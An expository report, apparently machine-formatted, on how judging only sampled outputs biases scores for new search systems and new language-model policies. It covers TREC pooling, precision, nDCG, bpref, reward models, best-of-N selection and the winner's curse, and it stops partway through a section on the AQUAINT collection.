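# Judging only sampled outputs: how it biases scores for new search systems and new AI policies

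## How judgments on sampled outputs become scores

Information retrieval is the field of computer science that builds and tests search systems. To compare search systems, researchers ask people to judge what the systems return, then turn those judgments into a score. A system may return any of several hundred thousand documents for a query, which is too many to judge, so evaluators judge a sample and keep the judgments for later use. Using those old judgments to score a new system is a problem because the new system may return documents that nobody judged.

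Developers of AI language models also collect judgments on a sample of model responses and use them to score models built later. Search researchers have studied the resulting errors since the 1990s. How far their findings apply to AI depends on how each kind of evaluation works, and search evaluation is simpler.

### Test collections and pooling

A search *test collection* consists of a set of documents, a set of *topics* (statements of what someone wants to find out) and relevance judgments that record which documents suit which topics (Sanderson, 2010, *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*). A researcher loads the documents into a search system, submits the topics and saves the ranked list returned for each. Together, these lists make up a *run*. A program then looks up each returned document in the judgments and computes a score. No user takes part, and anyone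 who has the collection can repeat the test.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is an evaluation exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1992. Voorhees and Harman's *Overview of the Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)* includes a typical topic, "sick building syndrome", which covers illnesses caused by asbestos or air conditioning but excludes work-related illnesses unrelated to the building, such as carpal tunnel syndrome. Under the working definition in NIST's *Data*, a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use information from it, even if only one short passage is relevant.

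The method goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian who worked at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, and researchers still call it the Cranfield paradigm. Soboroff (2024) lists its assumptions, which include a fixed document collection and a label for every document on every query. Cleverdon met the second assumption literally in a collection called Cranfield 2. For each of about 200 research papers, he asked the authors to write down the question their paper addressed and rate how relevant each of its references was. Students then checked all 1,400 documents against all 221 questions, about 310,000 pairs, and went back to the authors with anything the authors had missed.

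Judging every document for every topic does not scale to large collections. Sanderson recounts that by the mid-1970s, searching hundreds of thousands of documents was routine, but test collections were still orders of magnitude smaller, apparently because researchers insisted on knowing every relevant document. The collection for TREC-8, the 1999 round, has about 525,000 newspaper articles and government documents and 50 topics, which makes some 26 million document-topic pairs. At thirty seconds a pair, one person would need more than a hundred working years to judge them all.

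Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a way around this in 1975, called *pooling*. The *pool* is the set of outputs that evaluators choose for judging. In search, it is usually the union of the top results from several systems, and the *pool depth* is the number of top results each system contributes. Suppose the depth is three, system A's top documents are d1, d2 and d3, and system B's are d2, d4 and d1. The pool is then d1, d2, d3 and d4. Because d1 and d2 appear in both lists, an assessor judges four documents instead of six, and the rest of the collection stays unjudged.

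For TREC, Donna Harman and colleagues at NIST sent documents and topics to outside research groups, which sent back runs of up to 1,000 documents per topic. NIST merged the top results into a pool and sorted them by document number, so assessors could not tell how highly any system had ranked a document. The person who wrote a topic usually judged its pool.

For TREC-8, 41 groups submitted 129 runs. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) reports that NIST pooled 71 of the runs to depth 100, and that assessors judged 86,830 topic-document pairs across the 50 topics, about a third of one percent of all possible pairs. The smallest pool for a topic had 1,046 documents and the largest had 2,992.

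The systems that produced those 71 runs are *contributing systems*. The other 58 runs, and every system tested on TREC-8 since, were scored using judgments they had no part in selecting. A judgment set is *fair* if it is unbiased among contributing systems, and *reusable* if it is also unbiased towards non-contributing ones. TREC's scoring counts an unjudged document as not relevant, which this report calls *zero-filling*. Voorhees and colleagues explain the assumption behind it, which is that a pool with enough top-ranked documents from a diverse set of effective runs will contain most of the relevant documents.

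### From judgments to a score

The simplest measure is *precision at 10*, or P@10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant. A system with four relevant documents in its top ten scores 0.4. The order of those ten and the results below them don't affect the score. P@10 is easy to interpret but coarse because, as Voorhees and Harman point out, it changes only when a relevant document enters or leaves the top ten.

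*Average precision* takes the whole ranking into account. At each rank where a relevant document appears, compute the precision down to that rank. Add these values up and divide by R, the total number of relevant documents for the topic:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\cdot rel(k)$$

Here n is the number of documents in the ranking, P(k) is the precision in the top k, and rel(k) is 1 if the document at rank k is relevant and 0 otherwise. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system returns one at rank 1 and one at rank 3 but misses the third. The precisions at those ranks are 1 and 2/3, the missing document adds 0, and the average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.56. The mean over all topics is *mean average precision* (MAP), which was for years the standard summary score in search research.

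R should be the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, but with pooling it includes only those that assessors found in the pool. If a fourth relevant document exists outside the pool, the true score in the example is 1.67 divided by 4, or 0.42. So missing judgments can distort a system's score even when assessors have judged every document it returned.

Some collections have grades of relevance, for instance 0, 1 and 2. *Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG) adds up the grades and divides each by a discount that grows with the rank, so that a good document near the top earns more. Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen, who devised it, used the base-2 logarithm of the rank as the discount from rank 2 onwards:

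$$DCG(n) = rel(1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{rel(i)}{\log_2 i}$$

Sanderson works through a ranking with grades 2, 1, 2, 0, 1. Its DCG is 2 + 1 + 1.26 + 0 + 0.43, or 4.69. The best possible order of the same documents, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, has a DCG of 5.13. The ranking's nDCG is 4.69 divided by 5.13, or 0.91. Reordering the documents as 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 lowers it to 0.71. Another common version of DCG replaces the grade with 2^grade − 1 and uses log(rank + 1), so nDCG figures from different papers are not always comparable.

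Researchers usually care more about which system is better than about absolute scores. To check whether two ways of scoring agree, they rank the systems both ways and compute *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. If one method orders four systems A, B, C, D and another orders them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs keep their order and one flips, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Voorhees and Harman ranked 86 TREC-7 runs by P@10 and again by MAP, using the same judgments. Of the 3,655 pairs, 384 flipped, about one in ten, and tau was 0.79.

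Tau averages over all pairs of systems, so it barely changes when one system is badly misplaced. Suppose the true winner among 100 systems drops to 50th place and the rest keep their order. Only 49 of the 4,950 pairs flip, and tau is still 0.98. This weakness matters a good deal for new systems, so anyone who cares about a particular one has to check its rank as well.

Relevance is also a matter of opinion, which limits how precise these scores can be. In *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, Voorhees describes an experiment with three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from TREC-4. The judges disagreed, but the comparisons between systems stayed stable whichever set was used. Random disagreement like this does not favour any one system, but gaps in a pool might, because they depend on which systems contributed to it.

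### How evaluators judge a language model

A language model takes a *prompt*, such as a question or an instruction, and writes a *response*. It picks each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Two versions of a model are two policies, even if they differ only by a little extra training.

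Developers collect prompts, sample responses from one or more policies and have a judge evaluate the responses. The judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic check against a known answer. The judge usually compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected", forming a *preference pair*. Unlike a relevance judgment, a preference doesn't show whether either response is good, since both may be excellent or both wrong.

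Developers then train a *reward model*, a model that predicts from the judged responses how good any response is. It takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard way to connect these numbers to preferences, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

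$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the model gives the two responses. If they are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference, so a reward has no natural zero and no unit of quality.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, it lowers log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. This directly constrains the reward model's scores for responses that somebody compared. For every other response, the model extrapolates a score from patterns in the training pairs, and the formula doesn't guarantee that this score is right.

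Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-N* sampling, the developer samples N responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. If four responses get rewards of 0.3, 1.9, -0.5 and 1.1, the user sees the one at 1.9. The policy does not change, but users see only its highest-reward responses, which may be quite unlike its ordinary ones when N is large.

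*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* changes the policy in repeated rounds. In each round, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the policy may write in ways that were rare or absent in the responses people judged at the start, which makes it a *novel policy* relative to those judgments. Judgments are *on-policy* when they concern responses from the policy being evaluated or trained, and *off-policy* when the responses came from somewhere else. Judgments that start out on-policy can therefore become off-policy as training changes the policy.

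### Search and AI evaluation side by side

Many of the parts correspond.

| | Search | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Topic | Prompt |
| Output | Documents from a collection | A newly written response |
| Source of the judged sample | Contributing systems | Policies whose responses went to judges |
| Usual judgment | Relevant or not, or a grade | Better or worse than another response |
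| Usual score | P@10, MAP, nDCG | Share of correct answers, average reward |

On the AI side, however, people reuse old judgments through three different instruments, and it is easy to run them together.

*Stored judgments* are the closest to a TREC collection. Someone decides in advance what counts as correct, and a program checks each new response against that decision. Answer keys for mathematics questions and tests that run a model's code both work this way. Some of these checks cover every possible response. For example, Malik and colleagues include instructions such as answering without the letter "u", which a few lines of code can check in any new text. Most answer keys cover fewer of the possible responses, because a correct answer may take a form that the key's writer did not foresee.

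A *reward model* predicts a score instead of looking up a judgment. A search evaluator can count the unjudged documents in a ranking, but a reward model gives every response a score. A response unlike anything in its training data therefore gets a score that looks as reliable as any other.

A *benchmark for reward models* tests the predictor, not the policy. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts with stored responses from human writers or 20 models. For most prompts, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25 percent. The result measures how well the reward model scores those stored responses, but a developer who wants to train a new policy needs to know how well it will score that policy's responses, which are not in the benchmark.

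### A finite collection and an open space of responses

Search systems all draw on the same documents and tend to rank many of the same ones near the top. The 71 pooled runs of TREC-8 had 7,100 places per topic, filled by about 1,740 different documents on average. For TREC-7, Voorhees and Harman report 7,700 places and 1,605 documents. With this much overlap, a new system has a fair chance of returning documents that were already judged because other systems returned them. The gap in judgments is also limited, since NIST could judge all 525,000 documents for a topic if it had enough money.

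Free text has no such limit. If a model had only two acceptable choices for each word of a 100-word response, it could still write more than 10³⁰ different responses, and real models have far more freedom. One-word answers do repeat. "Name a color of the rainbow", a prompt from RewardBench 2, has seven correct answers, and a key can list them all. But responses of a few paragraphs will almost never be identical, whether they come from two policies or from one policy asked twice.

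TREC ran into this problem when it moved beyond documents. Its question-answering track, which began in 1999, asked systems for passages and answers, and Voorhees concludes that the judgments could not be used to score a completely new run. Patterns that match known answers were a partial solution and had to be used with care. For a question about what a golden parachute is, the assessor listed six concepts that an answer might contain, including that it pays executives who lose their jobs and that the pay is usually very generous. One system returned a sentence about lucrative stock options and a hefty salary for someone called Gifford if he was fired, and the assessor credited it with both concepts. The list could be reused, but a person still had to decide whether a new sentence matched it.

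Missing judgments also matter more when each output contains fewer items. One unjudged document in a top ten can shift P@10 by at most 0.1, but a language model usually gives one response per prompt, so if that response is unjudged, the whole result for the prompt is missing. Under zero-filling, a new policy that writes more than very short responses would score close to zero on nearly every prompt, however good it was, and so would competing policies. Evaluators therefore need a rule for applying old judgments to new text, either by matching the text to a key or by predicting its quality from *coverage*, the extent to which the judged responses include the kinds of response the new policy produces. Such a rule fills a few gaps in a deep search pool but supplies almost the entire score for a new language model.

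## What happens to a score when some outputs are unjudged

Take a system's top ten results for one topic, some of them unjudged. Let h be the unjudged share of the ten, p the share of the judged results that are relevant, and u the share of the unjudged results that an assessor would find relevant on reading them. The system's true precision is

$$\text{true score} = (1-h)\,p + h\,u$$

The ranking and the stored judgments give h and p but not u, so every way of scoring the system includes a guess about u.

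Zero-filling sets u to 0, which gives a score of (1 − h)p. This score is too low by hu, so it is never too high and is exactly right only if every unjudged result is bad. Another option is *deletion*, which drops the unjudged results and reports p, the precision among the judged ones. Its error, p minus the true score, is h(p − u). Deletion is therefore exactly right when the unjudged results are as good as the judged ones, too high when they are worse, and too low when they are better.

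Most evaluators want to compare systems, and some of the error may cancel in a comparison. If two systems each have 20 percent of their results unjudged, and half of those are relevant, zero-filling lowers both scores by 0.1 and leaves the difference unchanged. The comparison becomes biased when one system has more unjudged results than the other. This is usually the case between a contributing system, whose top results were all judged, and a new one. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC-COVID, a TREC collection of COVID-19 research, advises researchers to count the unjudged documents in their runs first. If the counts are similar, and especially if they are small, most measures give stable comparisons. If the counts differ widely, researchers should require a larger difference in scores or use a measure that tolerates unjudged documents. The advice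 is sound, but equal counts don't guarantee a fair comparison, because one system's unjudged documents may be much better than the other's.

### The same data with either system ahead

System A returns ten results, all judged, and six are good. System B also returns ten results, but only six are judged, and four of those are good. A scores 0.6, while B's score depends on how the four unjudged results are treated.

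| Good results among B's four unjudged | B's true score | B with zero-filling | B with deletion | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.67 | A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | B |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | B |

The recorded judgments are the same in every row, so zero-filling always puts A ahead and deletion always puts B ahead, whatever the value in the first column. If three of the four unjudged outputs are good, zero-filling scores B too low by 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3, and wrongly ranks it below A. If none is good, deletion scores B too high by 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.27, and wrongly ranks it above A.

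The usual defence of zero-filling is that u is close to 0 when the pool is deep and its contributors are varied. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, note that this is hard to reconcile with researchers' hope that new systems will improve on old ones, since one way to improve is to find relevant documents that the old ones missed. Zero-filling gives no credit for those documents. The defence also fails for shallow pools. Two systems pooled to depth 10 supply at most 20 documents, so if a topic has 60 relevant documents, at least 40 stay outside the pool. According to the TREC-COVID overview, there is no known way to tell whether a pool is too shallow without collecting more judgments.

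### Condensed lists and bpref

Deleting the unjudged documents from a whole ranking gives a *condensed list*. The remaining documents move up in their original order, and the evaluator computes any of the usual measures on them. Suppose a system's top five results are, in order: relevant, unjudged, nonrelevant, unjudged, relevant. The topic has no other known relevant documents. With zero-filling, average precision is (1 + 2/5)/2, or 0.70. On the condensed list, the second relevant document moves from rank 5 to rank 3, and average precision rises to (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. For P@10, condensing also brings in judged documents from below rank 10, so system B's condensed P@10 could differ a little from 0.67.

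An older measure, *bpref*, also uses only judged documents. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, started from the fact that P@10 and MAP treat a document that an assessor rejected exactly like one that nobody looked at. They wanted a measure that kept the two apart. The name is short for binary preference: for a given topic, a user should prefer any judged relevant document to any judged nonrelevant one, and bpref measures how often the ranking respects this. With R judged relevant and N judged nonrelevant documents,

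$$bpref = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{n(r)}{\min(R,N)}\right)$$

The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system returned, so relevant documents it did not return add nothing. The term n(r) is the number of judged nonrelevant documents ranked above document r, capped at R.

In *bpref bug*, Buckley (2005) corrects an error in the standard scoring program and works through a small example. The topic has six relevant and four nonrelevant judged documents. A run returns five of them, one nonrelevant followed by four relevant. Each relevant document returned has one nonrelevant document above it and contributes 1 − 1/4, so bpref is (4 × 3/4)/6, or 0.5. The faulty program divided by the number of nonrelevant documents the run returned, which was one, instead of four, and gave the run a score of 0. The error barely affected runs of 1,000 documents, but it could greatly lower the scores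 of short runs.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by randomly removing judgments from three TREC collections, in steps until 1 percent remained, and comparing each resulting ranking of systems with the ranking from the full set. They used a variant that considers at least ten nonrelevant documents. Kendall's tau stayed above 0.9 until half the judgments were gone on the noisiest collection, and until three quarters were gone on TREC-8. The rankings from MAP deteriorated faster. But bpref's scores drift away from average precision as judgments are removed, as Yilmaz and Aslam show in *Inferred AP*.

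Bpref is stable because it ignores unjudged documents, which is also its weakness. Placing ten unjudged documents at the top of a ranking, with everything below in the same order, does not change bpref, whether all ten are excellent or all are junk.

### Best-case and worst-case scores

An evaluator can also report a range instead of guessing. The lower end counts every unjudged result as bad, and the upper end counts every one as good. For precision, the range runs from (1 − h)p to (1 − h)p + h, so its width is h. System B's range is 0.4 to 0.8, which includes System A's 0.6, so the judgments aren't enough to tell which system is better. If B had returned eight judged results, seven of them good, and two unjudged ones, its range would be 0.7 to 0.9, and it would beat A even if both unjudged results were bad.

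*Rank-biased precision* (RBP) suits this approach well. It models a reader who looks at the first result and then moves on to each next one with a fixed probability b:

$$RBP = (1-b)\sum_{i} rel(i)\,b^{\,i-1}$$

Each rank has a fixed weight, so an unjudged document widens the range by the weight of its rank. If b is 0.8, the weight is 0.2 at rank 1 and about 0.027 at rank 10. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, splits the sum into a judged and an unjudged part. If each unjudged document is relevant with the same probability q, the expected value of the unjudged part is q times the total weight of the unjudged ranks. This is hu again, with each result weighted by its position.

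Park wanted a narrower range for an average over many topics, and the mathematics gives one. With 50 topics, the top ten results judged, ranks 11 to 100 unjudged and b at 0.8, the unjudged ranks can add anything from 0 to 0.107 to the mean score. If q is 0.2, Park's formula gives an expected addition of 0.021, and 95 percent of outcomes fall within 0.004 of it. But this interval is reliable only if q is known. If q were really 0.35, the expected addition would be 0.038, far outside the interval. Adding topics reduces the random variation from individual documents but doesn't correct a wrong guess at q. Park's simulations also show that the expected addition falls as systems get better at putting relevant documents first, because fewer are then left for the lower ranks.

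Ranges are harder to compute for measures that depend on the number of relevant documents in the collection. With nDCG, judging one more document relevant can raise both the ranking's gain and the gain of the best possible order, which nDCG divides by. *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, by Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, gives small examples in which the simple bounds fail. The examples use grades from 0 to 3, compute gain as 2^grade − 1, and score only the top two results.

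Suppose a system returns a document of grade 1 followed by an unjudged one, and no other relevant document is known. Counting the unjudged document as grade 0 makes the ranking perfect, so the supposed lower bound on nDCG is 1.00. Counting it as grade 3 means the system ranked a weak document above an excellent one, so the supposed upper bound is 0.71. If the unjudged document's true grade is 2, the nDCG is 0.80, which is below the supposed lower bound and above the supposed upper bound.

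One attempted repair, which keeps the divisor fixed by giving unjudged documents only grades that are still unused in the pool, also fails. If the unjudged document comes first and the grade-1 document second, no other relevant grade is left in the pool, and the upper bound is 0.63. But if the first document's true grade is 2, the ranking is perfect and its nDCG is 1.00. Fröbe and colleagues construct bounds that always hold, but for the first example they are 0.09 and 1.00, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. They found that the simple bounds rarely fail on real collections. Still, zero-filled nDCG is not a guaranteed minimum, and neither is zero-filled average precision, because the divisor can grow in both.

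### Why it matters how the gaps arose

Deletion works if the judged results are a fair sample of all the results. Statisticians have precise terms for this, which Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, take from Roderick Little and Donald Rubin. Write X for the complete set of values, here the relevance of every document, and M for the pattern of which values someone recorded. Data are *missing completely at random* if M does not depend on X at all, as when a coin flip decides whether an assessor reads each document. They are *missing at random* if

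$$P(M \mid X) = P(M \mid X_{\text{observed}})$$

Data are *missing at random* if the pattern of gaps can depend on recorded values but not on the missing ones. For example, judgments are missing at random when an assessor works through documents in arbitrary order and stops after finding ten relevant ones. Data are *not missing at random* if the pattern also depends on the missing values. In the simplest case, a value's chance of being recorded depends on the value itself.

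If judgments are missing completely at random, p and u are equal on average, and the errors from deleting unjudged results cancel out over many topics. If they are missing at random but not completely at random, a plain average over the judged results may be biased, but a suitable statistical model can correct it using the recorded data. If they are missing not at random, the recorded data alone are not enough to determine the size of the error.

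Marlin and colleagues measured such a case at LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could rate songs from one to five as they played. In 2006, the researchers asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and compared the results with ratings users had chosen to enter. For 5,400 users with enough earlier ratings, scores of four and five were many times rarer among the random songs. Users' habits partly explain the gap, since 94 percent said they "very often" rated songs they loved, but only 37 percent said the same of songs they felt neutral about. The station also played more of what users liked. A change of taste does not explain the gap, because about 1,700 ratings were for songs the same user had already rated, and these mostly agreed with the earlier ratings. The average of the chosen ratings greatly overstated how much users liked songs in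 general, which is the error of deletion when p exceeds u.

Marlin and colleagues also point out that the usual check would miss this slant. Researchers normally test a method for predicting ratings by hiding some of the recorded ratings and having the method predict them. The hidden ratings have the same slant as the rest, so a method can do well on them and badly on the songs that nobody chose to rate.

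Relevant documents are more likely to be ranked highly enough to enter a search pool, so unjudged documents should be relevant less often than judged ones. When Fröbe and colleagues simulated removing one contributing group at a time from a TREC collection called Robust04, about 4 percent of the documents that became unjudged were relevant, compared with 20 percent of the whole pool. When unjudged documents are relevant less often, scoring a system on a condensed list will tend to inflate its score.

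Buckley and Voorhees stated that bpref would be valid if, for a given system and rank, a document's chance of being in the pool did not depend on its relevance. They thought this condition reasonable for a system that returns documents for much the same reasons as the systems that contributed to the pool. But they warned that "a sufficiently novel good system" might work differently and return more nonrelevant documents from outside the pool, which bpref would not count. As reassurance, they noted that bpref and MAP largely agreed on the ranking of all the TREC-8 runs they used, including those that had not contributed to the pool. This is weak evidence about new systems, because both measures used the same judgments, and the non-contributing runs came from the same evaluation round and so were probably not very novel.

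Removing judgments at random is therefore a poor test of these remedies. Condensed lists did well in such tests, but Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, repeated the comparison with more realistic gaps, made by pooling fewer systems or taking fewer top-ranked documents from each. Condensed lists then lost their consistent advantage over ordinary measures that count unjudged documents as nonrelevant, though condensed average precision still generally did better than bpref. Evaluators can avoid the problem by randomly selecting documents to judge, with known probabilities, which is the approach behind inferred metrics, but they must set this up before judging begins.

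### Replacing the missing judgments with predictions

Instead of fixing u by a rule, an evaluator can predict it. Let v be the average score that a judge, such as a trained model, predicts for the unjudged outputs. The reported score is (1 − h)p + hv, and the error is

$$h\,(v-u)$$

Zero-filling sets v to 0, the best-case score sets it to 1, and deletion is equivalent to setting it to p. A learned judge can be more accurate than all of these because it uses the content of each output, but it can still make the score too high or too low. Suppose three of system B's four unjudged results are good. A strict judge that predicts 0.5 for each gives B a score of 0.6, which is 0.1 too low, and a lenient one that predicts 0.9 for each gives 0.76, which is 0.06 too high.

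Fröbe and colleagues' own method is a simple predictor that doesn't read the documents. It repeatedly draws grades for the unjudged documents and calculates the resulting spread of scores. It draws the grades according to their frequencies among the system's judged results, their frequencies in the whole pool, or the average of the two. If 20 percent of the pool is relevant, these choices correspond to setting v for system B to about 0.67, 0.2 or 0.43, which gives B a score of 0.67, 0.48 or 0.57. Only the first puts B ahead of A. The method usefully shows a spread of scores, but the centre of that spread still depends on an assumption about u.

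Language models can predict relevance from a document's text. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) removed relevant documents at random from the judgments of three TREC collections and had models judge the removed documents. With only 10 percent of the judgments left, the resulting system rankings matched the originals with an average tau of 0.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.87 for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. This shows that the models could recognise relevant documents that resembled the remaining ones. The result is weaker evidence about a new system's unjudged documents, which may be unlike anything in the pool. Those documents also often aren't relevant, so a judge's leniency would matter more.

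For a new language model, h is close to 1, so the error is roughly v − u, and deleting the unjudged outputs would leave almost nothing to score. For the formula to work, v and u must also be on the same scale, so a developer must first convert raw rewards into something like the probability that a response is acceptable.

### Choosing outputs by their predicted score

Even a judge that is right on average overestimates quality when it is used to select the best response. Suppose a policy writes several responses to a prompt, each with a true quality of 0.5. The judge predicts 0.7 or 0.3 for each, with equal chance and independently. Over all responses, v is 0.5 and the error is zero. If the policy draws four responses and keeps the one with the highest prediction, at least one gets 0.7 with probability 15/16, so the expected prediction for the winner is 0.7 × 15/16 + 0.3 × 1/16, or 0.675.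 Its true quality is still 0.5, so selection alone has raised v − u from 0 to 0.175. With two responses the difference is 0.1, and with sixteen it is almost 0.2.

If the responses really differ in quality, selection also finds better ones, and part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how much is not. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the judge's errors, both following bell curves and independent of each other. The best-scoring of N candidates is then overrated on average by

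$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_N$$

where κ_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. If s and e are both 0.1, the best of sixteen appears to be 0.25 above average and is really 0.125 above. Halving the judge's errors cuts the overstatement from 0.125 to 0.04. Errors that the judge makes equally on all candidates don't influence which one wins, but they stay in the reported score.

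Statisticians and economists call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang studied it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final instruction's score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

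Keeping only changes that look like improvements adds to the bias when most changes are harmful. Hu and Tang consider a change that lowers true performance by e, where e is one standard deviation of the measurement error. A single measurement does not overrate this change on average. But the change is kept only if the error is positive and larger than e, so when it is kept, it is overrated by about 1.53e on average.

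In these experiments the error came from having few questions, so adding questions reduced it. A learned judge's errors can be harder to reduce. If it overrates confident wrong answers, for instance, it will do so on every prompt, and repeating the judgments won't help. Hu and Tang identify the over-optimization of reward models as the corresponding problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

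*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the judged sample is random. In its example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the past data cover them uniformly at random, and an analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes. The line's average error over the past data can be arbitrarily small. The line rises with the number, so the analyst picks 1, where the line predicts the best outcome and the actual outcome is zero. Random sampling keeps the average error small across all the options, but the error can still be large at the one the analyst picks.

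## Experiments that remove a search system's contribution to the judgments

An evaluator can't know how many of a new system's unjudged results are good without judging them. But for a system that contributed to the pool, those judgments already exist, so the evaluator can delete the ones that only this system brought in and score it again. The drop in score estimates how much a similar system would lose if it arrived after the judging was over.

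### Deleting one run's unique documents

The *leave-out-uniques test* removes a search system's contribution to the judgments. A *unique relevant document* is a relevant document that only one contributing system put into the pool. The evaluator scores a run with the full judgments, deletes its unique relevant documents from them, and scores it again, with zero-filling now counting those documents as bad. The evaluator records the percentage change in the score, restores the judgments, and repeats the process for each contributing run. Evaluators usually report the average change over all these runs.

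Suppose a topic has four known relevant documents. Run A returns three of them, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, and only A contributed the one at rank 2 to the pool. A's average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/4, or 0.65. Removing that document from the judgments lowers A's score to (1 + 2/5)/3, or 0.47, a loss of 28 percent. Run B returns the three remaining relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 4, and its score rises from 0.60 to 0.81 because the topic now has three known relevant documents instead of four. A was slightly ahead of B and is now far behind, so A's percentage loss understates how much the comparison has changed.

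Justin Zobel, a computer scientist, ran the test on early TREC collections in 1998. He used 11-point average precision, an older measure related to average precision. It averages the precision at eleven levels of *recall*, the share of the relevant documents found. *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* (Soboroff, 2010) reports that the average run lost 2.2 percent on TREC-3 and 0.5 percent on TREC-5, and that the loss was much larger on topics with many known relevant documents. Zobel concluded in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* that the comparisons between systems appeared reliable, but that many relevant documents had probably not been found, so measured recall was too high.

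Those two conclusions are compatible if the missing documents hurt all systems about equally. According to NIST's summary of the study, the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. Donna Harman had already looked for missing documents directly, by having the same assessors judge the second hundred results of the runs in the TREC-2 and TREC-3 pools. They found an average of about one new relevant document per run.

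### Removing a whole team

Zobel removed one run at a time, which is too lenient when a team submits several versions of the same system. If two versions both return a document that no other team found, removing either run alone leaves that document in the judgments. A new system would have no other version in the pool to contribute its documents. The stricter version of the test therefore deletes every relevant document that only one team found.

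Under the strict version, TREC-8 runs lost an average of 0.78 percent of MAP. The largest loss was 9.9 percent, for a *manual* run, meaning one that a person helped to produce. No automatic run lost more than 3.85 percent. Soboroff takes this as evidence that manual runs enrich a collection for its later users. The result also suggests that the low average was partly due to the people who helped produce the manual runs, and that a TREC-8 pool built from automatic runs alone would have been less safe to reuse.

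Researchers considered losses of about 1 percent harmless because changing the assessors or the topics shifts scores by as much. On TREC-8, two systems whose MAP differs by 0.04 have about a 5 percent chance of swapping places on another set of 50 topics, while a loss of 0.78 percent from a MAP of 0.30 is about 0.002. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because a change of topics helps some systems and hurts others, whereas missing judgments tend to consistently lower the score of a system that did not contribute to the judgments.

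Cross-language collections, in which the queries and documents are in different languages, did much worse. The average loss was 6.3 percent on the TREC-8 cross-language collection and 8.0 percent on the one from 2001, which had Arabic documents. In the Arabic collection, nine of the 28 runs lost more than 10 percent. For seven of the 25 topics, more than half of the relevant documents had been found by only one team. The organisers suspected four causes: pools only 70 deep, topics with unusually many relevant documents, only ten participating teams, and large differences between the teams' techniques. They thought the last two mattered most. Voorhees adds in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that cross-language tasks rarely attracted manual runs aimed at finding as many relevant documents as possible.

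A year later, only one run on the new Arabic collection lost more than 5 percent, even though the number of teams had fallen to nine. Systems had matured. The organisers had also given the teams shared tools, including translation dictionaries and a machine translation system, and Soboroff notes that these may have made the teams' results more alike. If so, part of the improvement came from teams having fewer unique documents to lose, which would not make the scores of an outside system that works differently any more reliable.

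### The AQUAINT collection

In 2005, two TREC tracks built a collection called AQUAINT from about 1,033,000 news articles. They reused 50 topics that assessors had already judged on an older collection of about 529,000 documents. Fifty runs contributed to the pool, and they returned so many different documents that NIST only had the resources to judge the top 55 from each run instead of the usual 100. The staff still expected a good collection because simulated pools of depth 50 had worked well on older collections and the contributing systems were unusually varied.

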